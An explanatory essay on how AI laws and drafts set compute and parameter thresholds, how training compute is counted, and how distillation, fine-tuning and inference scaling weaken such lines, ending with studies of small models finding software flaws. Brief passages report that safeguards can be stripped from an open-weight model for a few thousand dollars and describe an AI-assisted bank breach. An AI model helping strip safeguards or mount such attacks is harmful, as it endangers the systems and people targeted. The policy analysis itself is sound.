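Most laws and drafts that single out powerful AI models do so by training compute, and most of those use the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros; each step up in the exponent is a factor of ten). Model size has played a smaller part, although a Chinese draft of October 2026 gives it a prominent one. Training compute used to rise with model size, but that link has weakened. A developer can now build a model with 40 times as many parameters as another and use only slightly more computation to train it.

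### Counting the operations

A language model reads text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. In training, the computer then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

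C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures Meta published for the larger of its first Llama 3 models in 2024:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Engineers call this a dense model because it uses every parameter for every token. Many newer models are sparse, meaning they contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Cui (2026), in *包揽全球前五！中国大模型靠什么领跑？*, compares this to a company that employs dozens of specialists but calls in only the few best suited to a task, and explains that Chinese developers generally build their models this way to make them cheaper to run. This design also reduces training compute, since no arithmetic is done with inactive parameters. For a sparse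 model, N is therefore the number of active parameters only.

Now imagine a sparse model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The sparse model is 40 times larger than the dense one but took only 1.4 times as much computation to train. An official who put all 2.8 trillion parameters into the formula by mistake would get 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 56 times too high and above every threshold in law.

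The formula is approximate. For example, it leaves out the work of relating the tokens in a passage to each other, which grows with the length of the passage. An auditor can also calculate the figure from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, running at 40% of it for 26 days, perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. An auditor who knows the model's design and has the data centre's records can compare the two results, and a large gap would need explaining.

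### What goes into the total

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025). Two honest developers with perfect records could therefore report different totals for the same model. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad collection of data. They leave out test runs and the later stages, in which developers fine-tune the model on narrower data or reward it for good answers.

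Laws differ on which computation counts toward a model's training total. The European Union counts everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, treated a fine-tuned copy as a new model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. California's later law, SB 53, adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run.

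These choices can decide whether a model crosses a line. The sparse model above, at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, is just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Suppose a model with the same number of active parameters generated 12 trillion of its 30 trillion training tokens. Generating a token takes only the forward step, about two operations per active parameter, so the synthetic text would add 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting them would raise the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, without changing the finished model.

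### The thresholds in law

| Measure | Line | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10²⁶ operations; more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | report to the government | revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ operations or more, unpublished weights only | licence to export the weights | never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
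| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | has applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ operations | publish safety information, report incidents | took effect January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ operations | similar to California's | takes effect January 2027 |
| China's Announcement No. 48 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking | licence to export the technology | draft |

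The first compute threshold came in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, which required companies to report on any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". They had to describe their training plans, protection of the weights and safety test results. Without the word "integer", a developer could have escaped the rule by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The order also set a threshold for data centres of 10²⁰ operations per second. A data centre running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

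For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the reporting threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. Such models learn from a narrow kind of data, so they might become dangerous with far less computation than a general-purpose model. EvolutionaryScale, a US company, reported that training its protein model ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. This is the only threshold in the table that fits the design model among the four test cases. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and none of the other five thresholds replaced it.

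Executive Order 14110 also had a size test, which attracted less notice. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covered only models with "at least tens of billions of parameters" that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at seriously dangerous tasks. The compute figure was a stopgap for the reporting duty until the Commerce Department worked out better technical conditions.

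The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office in January 2025, would have put model weights under export control for the first time. It applied to models trained on 10²⁶ operations or more whose developers had not published the weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, but the Department of Commerce did not formally rescind it until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule mainly about who may use American chips remotely. The later rule confirms that the earlier one was never enforced, so there is no record of how a compute limit on exported weights works in practice.

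### A presumption instead of a definition

The European Union's AI Act instead treats training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in that group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

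A developer whose model crosses the 10²⁵ line, or is going to, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act: the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the model's reach. The Act sets no threshold for the number of parameters. It presumes a wide reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access.

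The Commission gave two more compute thresholds in guidelines published in July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

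The tenfold difference between the European and American lines was large in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That would have put it above the EU line but below the US one. American officials were aiming at the next generation of models, while the Europeans also wanted to cover the current one.

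California and New York kept the American compute threshold and added a revenue test. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Every developer of such a model must, among other duties, publish basic safety information at release and report serious incidents to the state. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, must also publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks. A state department must review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

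New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a two-part definition of a frontier model. A model qualified if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, or if a developer made it by distilling such a model (training a new model on the larger one's outputs) at a cost of over $5 million. The second part was an unusual attempt to cover models that gain a larger model's abilities without repeating its training computation. The governor signed the bill in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

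### China's draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, Announcement No. 48, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Exports of 14 would be banned, and exports of the other 26 would require a licence.

The announcement leaves the technical limits to an annex. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Guangzhou magazine *Nanfengchuang*, sets them out. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

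- its training compute is at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a leading world level, which means a place in the top ten.

The compute figure is the same as in the abandoned American rule, but the other two conditions have no counterpart there. Chinese officials certainly had access to the American rule. CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry, published a translation, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), in May 2025, with a note expressing the hope that it would be useful to government departments.

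Other items in the draft use different tests. A model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" could not leave the country at all if it provides services, and one trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence. The draft also sets performance limits for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. One limit covers planning technology that can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and 90% success in completing the parts. Another covers systems that coordinate 60 or more agents. The limit for computing clusters is 10,000 accelerator chips.

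The ministry's public summary gives no numerical threshold for the items closest to weapons. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that the draft bans the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restricts technology for finding software flaws with AI. A ministry spokesperson said that the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. So the drafters used compute, size and rank for models in general, but described a function where they had a particular danger in mind. The line between the two cyber items resembles the one that Wassenaar members struggled with after 2013. A general-purpose language model that both finds flaws and writes exploits would be hard to place on either side of it.

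Under the spokesperson's test, an export occurs when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count, though a company that installs it on its own overseas cloud could get a licence almost automatically. Selling access over the internet would not count, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the draft excludes access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program call another. A foreign user could therefore ask a restricted Chinese model anything, including how to break into a computer, as long as the model stayed on the developer's servers. This exclusion makes sense if the aim is to keep valuable technology in China, but it does little to prevent attacks, except that the developer can still monitor customers and cut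 them off.

The draft also excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. If a developer wants to publish a new model, the ministries promise a licence more or less on application. These terms are gentler than some observers had expected. Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) said in August that Beijing was moving towards a system in which basic models would circulate freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

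The public could comment until 15 November 2026, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Meanwhile, a temporary rule has required companies since 16 October to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must state who will receive the technology and what it is for. They must also register deals that were already under way on 16 October.

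### One model, several answers

The three conditions for large models can give conflicting results, as Kimi K3 shows. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model in July 2026. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, 800 billion more than the draft's size limit.

Kimi K3's training compute is probably well below the draft's limit. The sparse model in the worked example has the same total size as Kimi K3, but its 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens are plausible guesses. They are in line with Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2, which had a trillion parameters, activated 32 billion of them and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Kimi K3's true figures are both double the guesses, the total is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the European line but about a third of 10²⁶. To reach 10²⁶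 on 30 trillion tokens, the model would have to activate about 556 billion parameters, or a fifth of its total, compared with around 3% for Kimi K2. A very long stage of reinforcement learning could close some of the gap.

Rong puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, which is under the size limit, but also among the world's top ten models. A size test alone would restrict Kimi K3 but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Adding the ranking test would restrict DeepSeek-V4-Pro as well.

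However, a ranking, unlike a count, requires somebody to choose the list. In August 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked first by use in the weekly figures of OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach many companies' models. Cui attributes its lead largely to its low price of one yuan per million input tokens. A ranking by exam-style tests would put other models on top. On any list, a model's place also depends on its rivals. A model in tenth place becomes free to export as soon as a better one appears, even though its capabilities have not changed. This keeps the rule up to date without amendments and suits a government that wants to protect its companies' lead, but it would suit a rule about weapons only if the models that dropped out of the top ranks were harmless.

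The draft would barely restrict Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because their developers have published the weights. Rong expects the same for the open version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters. The draft would instead hold back Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is of similar size but has secret weights. Developers have continued to publish weights while the draft is pending. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reported on 21 November that Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the newspaper called the largest open model in the world.

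The American rule had the same exemption for open weights, so both governments' export thresholds covered only weights that the developer was already guarding. The exemption is practical for copies already downloaded, because no licence can recall them. But a state worried about misuse would want its strictest check just before publication, when the Chinese draft offers a nearly automatic licence. The EU does more here, because its Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork only if their models don't count as a systemic risk.

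### Is there any reason to count parameters?

Parameter count is hardly a better measure of ability than compute, and rules based on it also invite evasion. For example, the designers of a sparse model can get under a size limit by leaving out some of the experts, cutting the model from 2.1 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion, probably with little loss of quality. Battleship designers had to sacrifice more to meet the weight limits in the Washington Naval Treaty.

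A size limit has one practical advantage, which is that anyone who holds the file of weights can count the parameters in minutes. No one can tell from the file how long the training took, so an export official examining a shipment of weights would have to rely on the developer's records for training compute. This may be why a draft about exports included a size limit when almost every domestic law uses compute, although the Chinese ministries have not given that reason.

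### The argument for a compute threshold

The paper by Pistillo and colleagues and *Training Compute Thresholds* by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for compute as a dividing line. They are not wholly independent, since Heim co-wrote both. Their argument has four premises.

1. The danger of a general-purpose model follows its capability.
2. Capability follows training compute.
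3. Officials can know a model's training compute before training begins, and can check it afterwards.
4. Few developers use enough of it to be caught.

**Danger and capability.** A model that programs better will also, other things being equal, find more software flaws, and one that knows more chemistry can give more help to a poisoner. This premise is about general-purpose models, which learn useful and harmful skills from the same data. Among the test cases, it is most convincing for the language model. It does not apply to the drone network, whose danger comes from the explosive it steers. That network has perhaps ten million parameters, so far below every threshold that a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover the software in a phone camera. How dangerous a capable model is in practice also depends on who can use it and with what safeguards. Pistillo and colleagues accept that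 compute does not track every risk from AI.

**Capability and compute.** The support here comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers have fitted to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss, a measure of its error when it guesses the next token of a text it has not seen. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

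L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms shrink as parameters and training data grow. For the dense model in the worked example, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86. With ten times the compute, divided evenly between a larger model and more data, the loss falls to about 1.81. This small drop removes 30% of the removable error.

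Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, but useful abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, whose early, smaller versions could hardly add, subtract or multiply until performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from how the tests are scored. If an answer is marked only right or wrong, a model that is steadily getting closer to the right answer scores nothing until it reaches it, and then seems to improve suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues answer that right or wrong is often what matters, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or doesn't. The same is true of an exploit, which either breaks into the target computer or fails.

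Sudden jumps in ability make compute a poorer guide to what any particular model can do. Nobody can tell from a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP whether a model will be able to break into a bank. But sudden jumps also give officials a reason to examine any model trained on more compute than the ones they have already tested, because past results are then a weak assurance. The premise therefore supports using a compute threshold to decide which models to examine much better than using one to decide which models are dangerous. It is also the premise with the most evidence against it, partly because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

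A developer knows roughly how much compute a large training run will use before it starts, because it has to reserve chips, power and money months ahead. Capability can't be tested that early, because the model does not exist yet. After the run, the total can be checked against cloud invoices, electricity records and the developer's own logs. Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to game, since a developer that cuts compute to stay under it will usually get a worse model. Disagreements over how to count fine-tuning and synthetic data matter only near the threshold, since they might raise a total from 9 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations, but hardly to 10²⁶.

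**Compute thresholds cover few developers.** Large training runs are expensive. A rough estimate of the cost assumes chips that each have a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run at 40% of that speed, and rent for $2 an hour.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 69,000 | $140,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | $140 million |

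A threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempts universities, hobbyists and nearly all companies. One of 10²⁵ begins to cover well-funded start-ups. A threshold of 10²³ for general-purpose models would cover many research groups, which is one reason Executive Order 14110 used that figure only for biological data.

These costs fall as chips improve, and developers also spend more. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, a leading developer goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in 17 to 20 months, and companies with smaller budgets follow. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models over time, as the limit on computer speed did in the 1990s. Raising the threshold would keep that number down, but the models it no longer covered would be no safer than before. Both papers recommend that regulators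 revise their thresholds regularly, and the EU and California provide for this.

If all four premises are even roughly true, compute is an easy way to choose which models deserve a closer look. Neither paper goes further. Heim and Koessler call the threshold an initial filter that should not by itself determine what a developer must do to reduce risk, and Pistillo and colleagues describe it as a trigger for further scrutiny. Most of the laws in the table use it this way, imposing only duties to report, test or publish. The two export measures, however, require a licence based on the same number, so an exporter with a harmless model may lose the sale while officials decide.

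## How dangerous ability comes apart from compute and size

The case for a compute threshold depends most on its second premise, that a model's ability follows from the computation used to train it. In an early and much-cited critique of this premise, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that nobody knows with any confidence how a model's risk depends on its training compute, that the link keeps shifting, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She also pointed out that no model then in use met the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule was based on a belief about future models. This second objection is weaker, because a rule meant to prevent misuse has to be in place before the harm occurs.

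*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways a developer can make a model more capable while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a model, using existing models to teach new ones, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using more computation when the model runs. Pistillo and Villalobos support thresholds, and Pistillo co-wrote one of the two main defences of them. Better training methods also weaken a threshold, even if no developer is trying to evade it.

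### Training gets cheaper every year

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, through better network designs, better data and better training procedures. Suppose the saving is threefold each year. A result that once took 10²⁶ operations then needs, three years later,

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

That is below both the EU and American thresholds. At the rental prices assumed in the earlier estimates, the cost of training falls from $140 million to about $5 million.

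The true rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, collects estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Because the savings compound, the gap between these estimates widens every year.

| Yearly saving | Operations needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ | Years until one graphics card could do the training in a year |
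|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 15 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 9 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 6 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

The last column assumes that a card sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 3 × 10²¹ a year, and that cards do not improve. This column matters because *The Closing Window* treats a single consumer graphics card as the point where control through compute would probably become infeasible. Such control becomes difficult well before that, once a dangerous model needs only a small cluster that no authority monitors.

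Part of the disagreement is about method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) scores models on a common capability scale, then looks for later models that match an earlier one's score with less training compute. This measures the savings directly, but it counts anything that saves compute as algorithmic progress, including training on text from a stronger model.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges the idea of a steady yearly rate of progress. It traces most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: developers replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, and they began training smaller models on more data for the same budget. Both changes save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Since the largest runs grew about fourfold a year over the same period, the measured yearly gain may mostly reflect growing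 budgets. If so, someone with a small cluster has gained much less than the averages suggest, and the right-hand column of the table is too pessimistic. But the finding rests partly on extrapolation and concerns only pre-training, so it gives little reassurance about gains from distillation or from computation after training.

### Which way should the threshold move?

Officials can update a compute threshold that has become outdated. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, quotes the clause of the EU's AI Act that requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware.

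Experts disagree about whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service on how to apply the EU threshold, recommended raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). *The Closing Window* argues that a threshold has to come down as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

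Both recommendations make sense because they serve different aims. A threshold meant to select the few most advanced models for examination should rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which the *International AI Safety Report* says is growing about fivefold a year. A threshold meant to catch every model that can do a particular dangerous thing should fall as fast as the compute needed to train such a model. If both thresholds start at 10²⁶ and the compute needed falls to a third each year, then after two years the first will be 2.5 × 10²⁷ and the second 1.1 × 10²⁵, a 225-fold difference.

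A rule about weapons needs the second line, because an ability to break into banks is just as dangerous after better models appear. That line soon falls to an amount of compute that ordinary companies can use. To set it, officials also need to know how much less compute the particular ability they fear now takes, and published estimates of the reduction for ability in general differ by a factor of 30.

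California legislators tried to avoid this problem in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a May draft of Senate Bill 1047 that covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, "as assessed using benchmarks". With that wording, the bill would have continued to cover models of that ability as training methods improved, without any amendment. The compute figure would have become almost redundant, because benchmarks would have determined which models the bill covered. The final version of the bill left this wording out.

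### Building on a model that already exists

Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model, and Pistillo and Villalobos argue that it mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. They want a rule that ignores routine fine-tuning but catches a developer who stops just below the compute threshold and then retrains heavily under another name.

They set the boundary by asking how much extra compute produces a measurable improvement. In the formula they use, a model's error falls with the 0.15 power of compute, and a 2% fall is the smallest that stands out from random variation. The compute must then grow by a factor of

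0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%. They round this up to 15% and propose to count fine-tuning only above that share. The EU's line for modified models, a third of the original compute, is looser, and by the same formula corresponds to a fall in error of about 4%.

The 15% rule is sensible for general ability but less sensible for weapons. It measures error across all kinds of text, whereas a malicious user may want to improve one skill. Pistillo and Villalobos show that a language model fine-tuned on mathematics got much better at it with under 10% of its original compute. They also cite a method that greatly improved results on many tasks using between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

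Removing a model's safeguards can cost even less. In a joint report on Chinese AI models published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the price of removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of compute. At the rental price assumed earlier, $5,000 pays for about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/25,000 of 10²⁶. Removing the safeguards gives users access to abilities the model already has, and it takes too little compute to reach any plausible threshold on fine-tuning.

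In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, copies its parameters into part of a larger one, and trains the larger one from there. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute, and suggest halving the threshold for expanded models, or cutting it to a fifth to be cautious. The largest saving came from an image model. Most of the language models were small, early ones such as BERT and GPT-2, so the savings for a modern model are uncertain. Cumulative compute counts, like the EU's, already include both stages, and a saving of half matters only for models near the threshold.

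### Distillation

Distillation can save more compute, and it raises the question of whose compute to count. The developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and collects its answers, which often include the reasoning steps as well as the conclusions. The developer then trains a weaker or smaller model, the student, to produce the same answers. This takes less compute because the student only has to learn to imitate solutions that the teacher's developer already used compute to work out.

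Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut compute by up to 90%. For example, Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. But several of their examples show only that the student is smaller, and a smaller student may also be worse. Where they compare distilled and ordinary models at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute. They also describe kickstarting, a related reinforcement learning technique in which the student learns from a teacher's demonstrations but can still improve on them. One such student matched a model trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and then surpassed it by 42%.

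Suppose a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It generates 500 billion tokens of answers, at two operations per parameter per token, which takes 2 × 10²³ operations. A student model with 20 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including those answers, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If a regulator adds the operations used to generate the answers, as the EU does for synthetic data, the student's total rises to only 1.4 × 10²⁴. It passes 10²⁶ only if the regulator also counts the teacher's own training.

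Pistillo and Villalobos would regulate the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or else set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. The first option closes a loophole in which a company trains a huge teacher, never sells it and markets only the student. Harned describes a European version of this loophole, in which the teacher stays off the EU market, though the Commission could still designate the student on other grounds. But taken literally, the rule covers every small model that learned anything from a large one. A hospital that uses a leading model to write a few thousand practice questions for its appointment assistant would become the developer of a regulated model. New York's original bill dealt with this by covering only distillation that cost more than $5 million, but a cheaper student can still be dangerous.

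Any such rule also requires someone to know which model was the teacher. According to the House committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted in this way. But "much" is imprecise, the committees were also arguing for penalties on extraction, and Chinese laboratories publish original methods. Still, a developer that obtained its training data under false names is unlikely to report the teacher's compute, and the teacher's owner may not know that the student exists. An inspector at the student's data centre would find accurate records of a modest training run, which would not include the teacher's compute.

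### More computation after training

A trained model gives better answers when it uses more computation to produce them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In sequential scaling, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, checking and revising as it goes. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and the user or another program picks the best. In experiments, each tenfold increase in computation tends to add about the same number of percentage points to accuracy, until the gains run out.

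Parallel attempts are easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300. These figures assume that the tries are independent, but real attempts are less so because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The user must also be able to recognise a success, which is easy for an exploit but hard for an essay.

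Pistillo and Villalobos report that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute generally makes up for about 100 times less training compute, after which the gains level off. In mathematics and programming the gains continue further, and 100,000 to a million times more inference compute makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. These figures come from a 2023 analysis and will differ between tasks, but they suggest that training compute is an especially poor guide to the skills that matter most in cyberattacks.

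Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose counting training compute and compute per request together. If a model trained on 10²⁴ operations normally uses about 10¹¹ per request, but its developer runs it at 10¹⁴, a thousandfold increase, it would be treated as if it had been trained on 100 times as many operations, or 10²⁶. They concede that few companies would evade a threshold this way, since the extra cost recurs with every customer request.

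That reassurance does not hold for an attacker, who may need only one success. It also depends on the developer controlling how long the model runs. With open weights the user controls this, so the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. A combined count could work when a company serves a model from its own computers, but not when it publishes the weights.

Training for reasoning complicates the count further. Developers now reward models for reaching correct answers through long chains of reasoning, which teaches them to make good use of extra inference. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, this stage took less than a tenth as much compute as the pre-training of GPT-4o. It improved the model far more than the same compute would have done in pre-training. A law that adds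 the two kinds of compute together therefore treats operations as equal when they add different amounts of ability. Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. That growth would have to slow once reasoning training took up most of the compute budget, but by then the same total would indicate a different level of ability than it did in 2023.

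Tools also add ability by turning a language model, which only produces text, into an agent that can run programs, read the results, store notes and try again. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the surrounding software can account for as much of the ability as the model does. A group of weaker models can also outdo a stronger one. Harned describes an experiment in which six open models, each reading the others' drafts, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of chat answers, although none of the six had crossed 10²⁶ operations. That test measured how well people would like the answers, not attack skill. The House report gives a more worrying case. According to public reports, an attacker using an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model inside it breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026.

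Ansari proposes that regulators monitor models when they run as well as when they are trained, and rates twenty ways to do so. Commercial providers already have the technical basis for fifteen of them, including customer checks. None is adequate against a government that runs the model itself, and all are weaker when a model runs on private hardware.

### How much can small models do in cyberattacks?

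In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Other researchers soon asked how much of that skill small models already had. Most of them worked for companies that sell security software, and several stand to gain if people conclude that the system around a model matters more than the model itself.

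Fort works for AISLE, one of those companies. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested eight inexpensive models on two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. He isolated the faulty code and gave it to the models with some explanation of its purpose. All eight recognised the first flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, where a program copies data from an outsider into a fixed-size space without checking the data's length. The smallest model had about 20 billion parameters and used 3.6 billion at a time. The second flaw, in OpenBSD, involves numbers that wrap round to the beginning when they grow too large. Only one model explained it fully, and Fort had told the models in his question to think about wraparound.

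After a reader's challenge, Fort repeated the FreeBSD test on the repaired code. Of the six models he reran, only one consistently recognised the repair. Three reported a flaw every time, in both the faulty and the repaired versions, so their success on the faulty one may be weak evidence that they understood the code.

The main objection is that Fort had done the hardest part by choosing the code. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this with three leading commercial models and two open ones, and none found either flaw without very revealing hints. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the models received tools, the right file and an instruction to find vulnerabilities. They mostly failed even when the researchers named the function. Fort replied in the comments that his snippets were toy experiments, and that AISLE's full system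 had found six flaws in the widely used program curl after Mythos had found one. The curl result supports his claim about systems, but AISLE uses a range of models, so it does not show what small ones can do.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) helps show the effect of pointing a model to the faulty code. David and Gervais gave three large models the complete files containing six flaws linked to Mythos, up to 4,461 lines long, and allowed three attempts at each flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1, and the open model Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 had recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time when Fort showed it only the faulty function. Given the whole file, it missed the same flaw in all three attempts, usually because it settled on another suspicious passage.

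Cheap models did better in the largest test. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), also from AISLE, tested ten inexpensive models on 95 real flaws that the company's system had found in eight software projects. For each flaw, the models received one to seven files, with a median total of 911 lines, and no description of the flaw. Each model scanned the files four times. The best, a small commercial model, found 65 of the 95 flaws, and the best open model found 62. The smallest open model, with 21 billion parameters, found 40.

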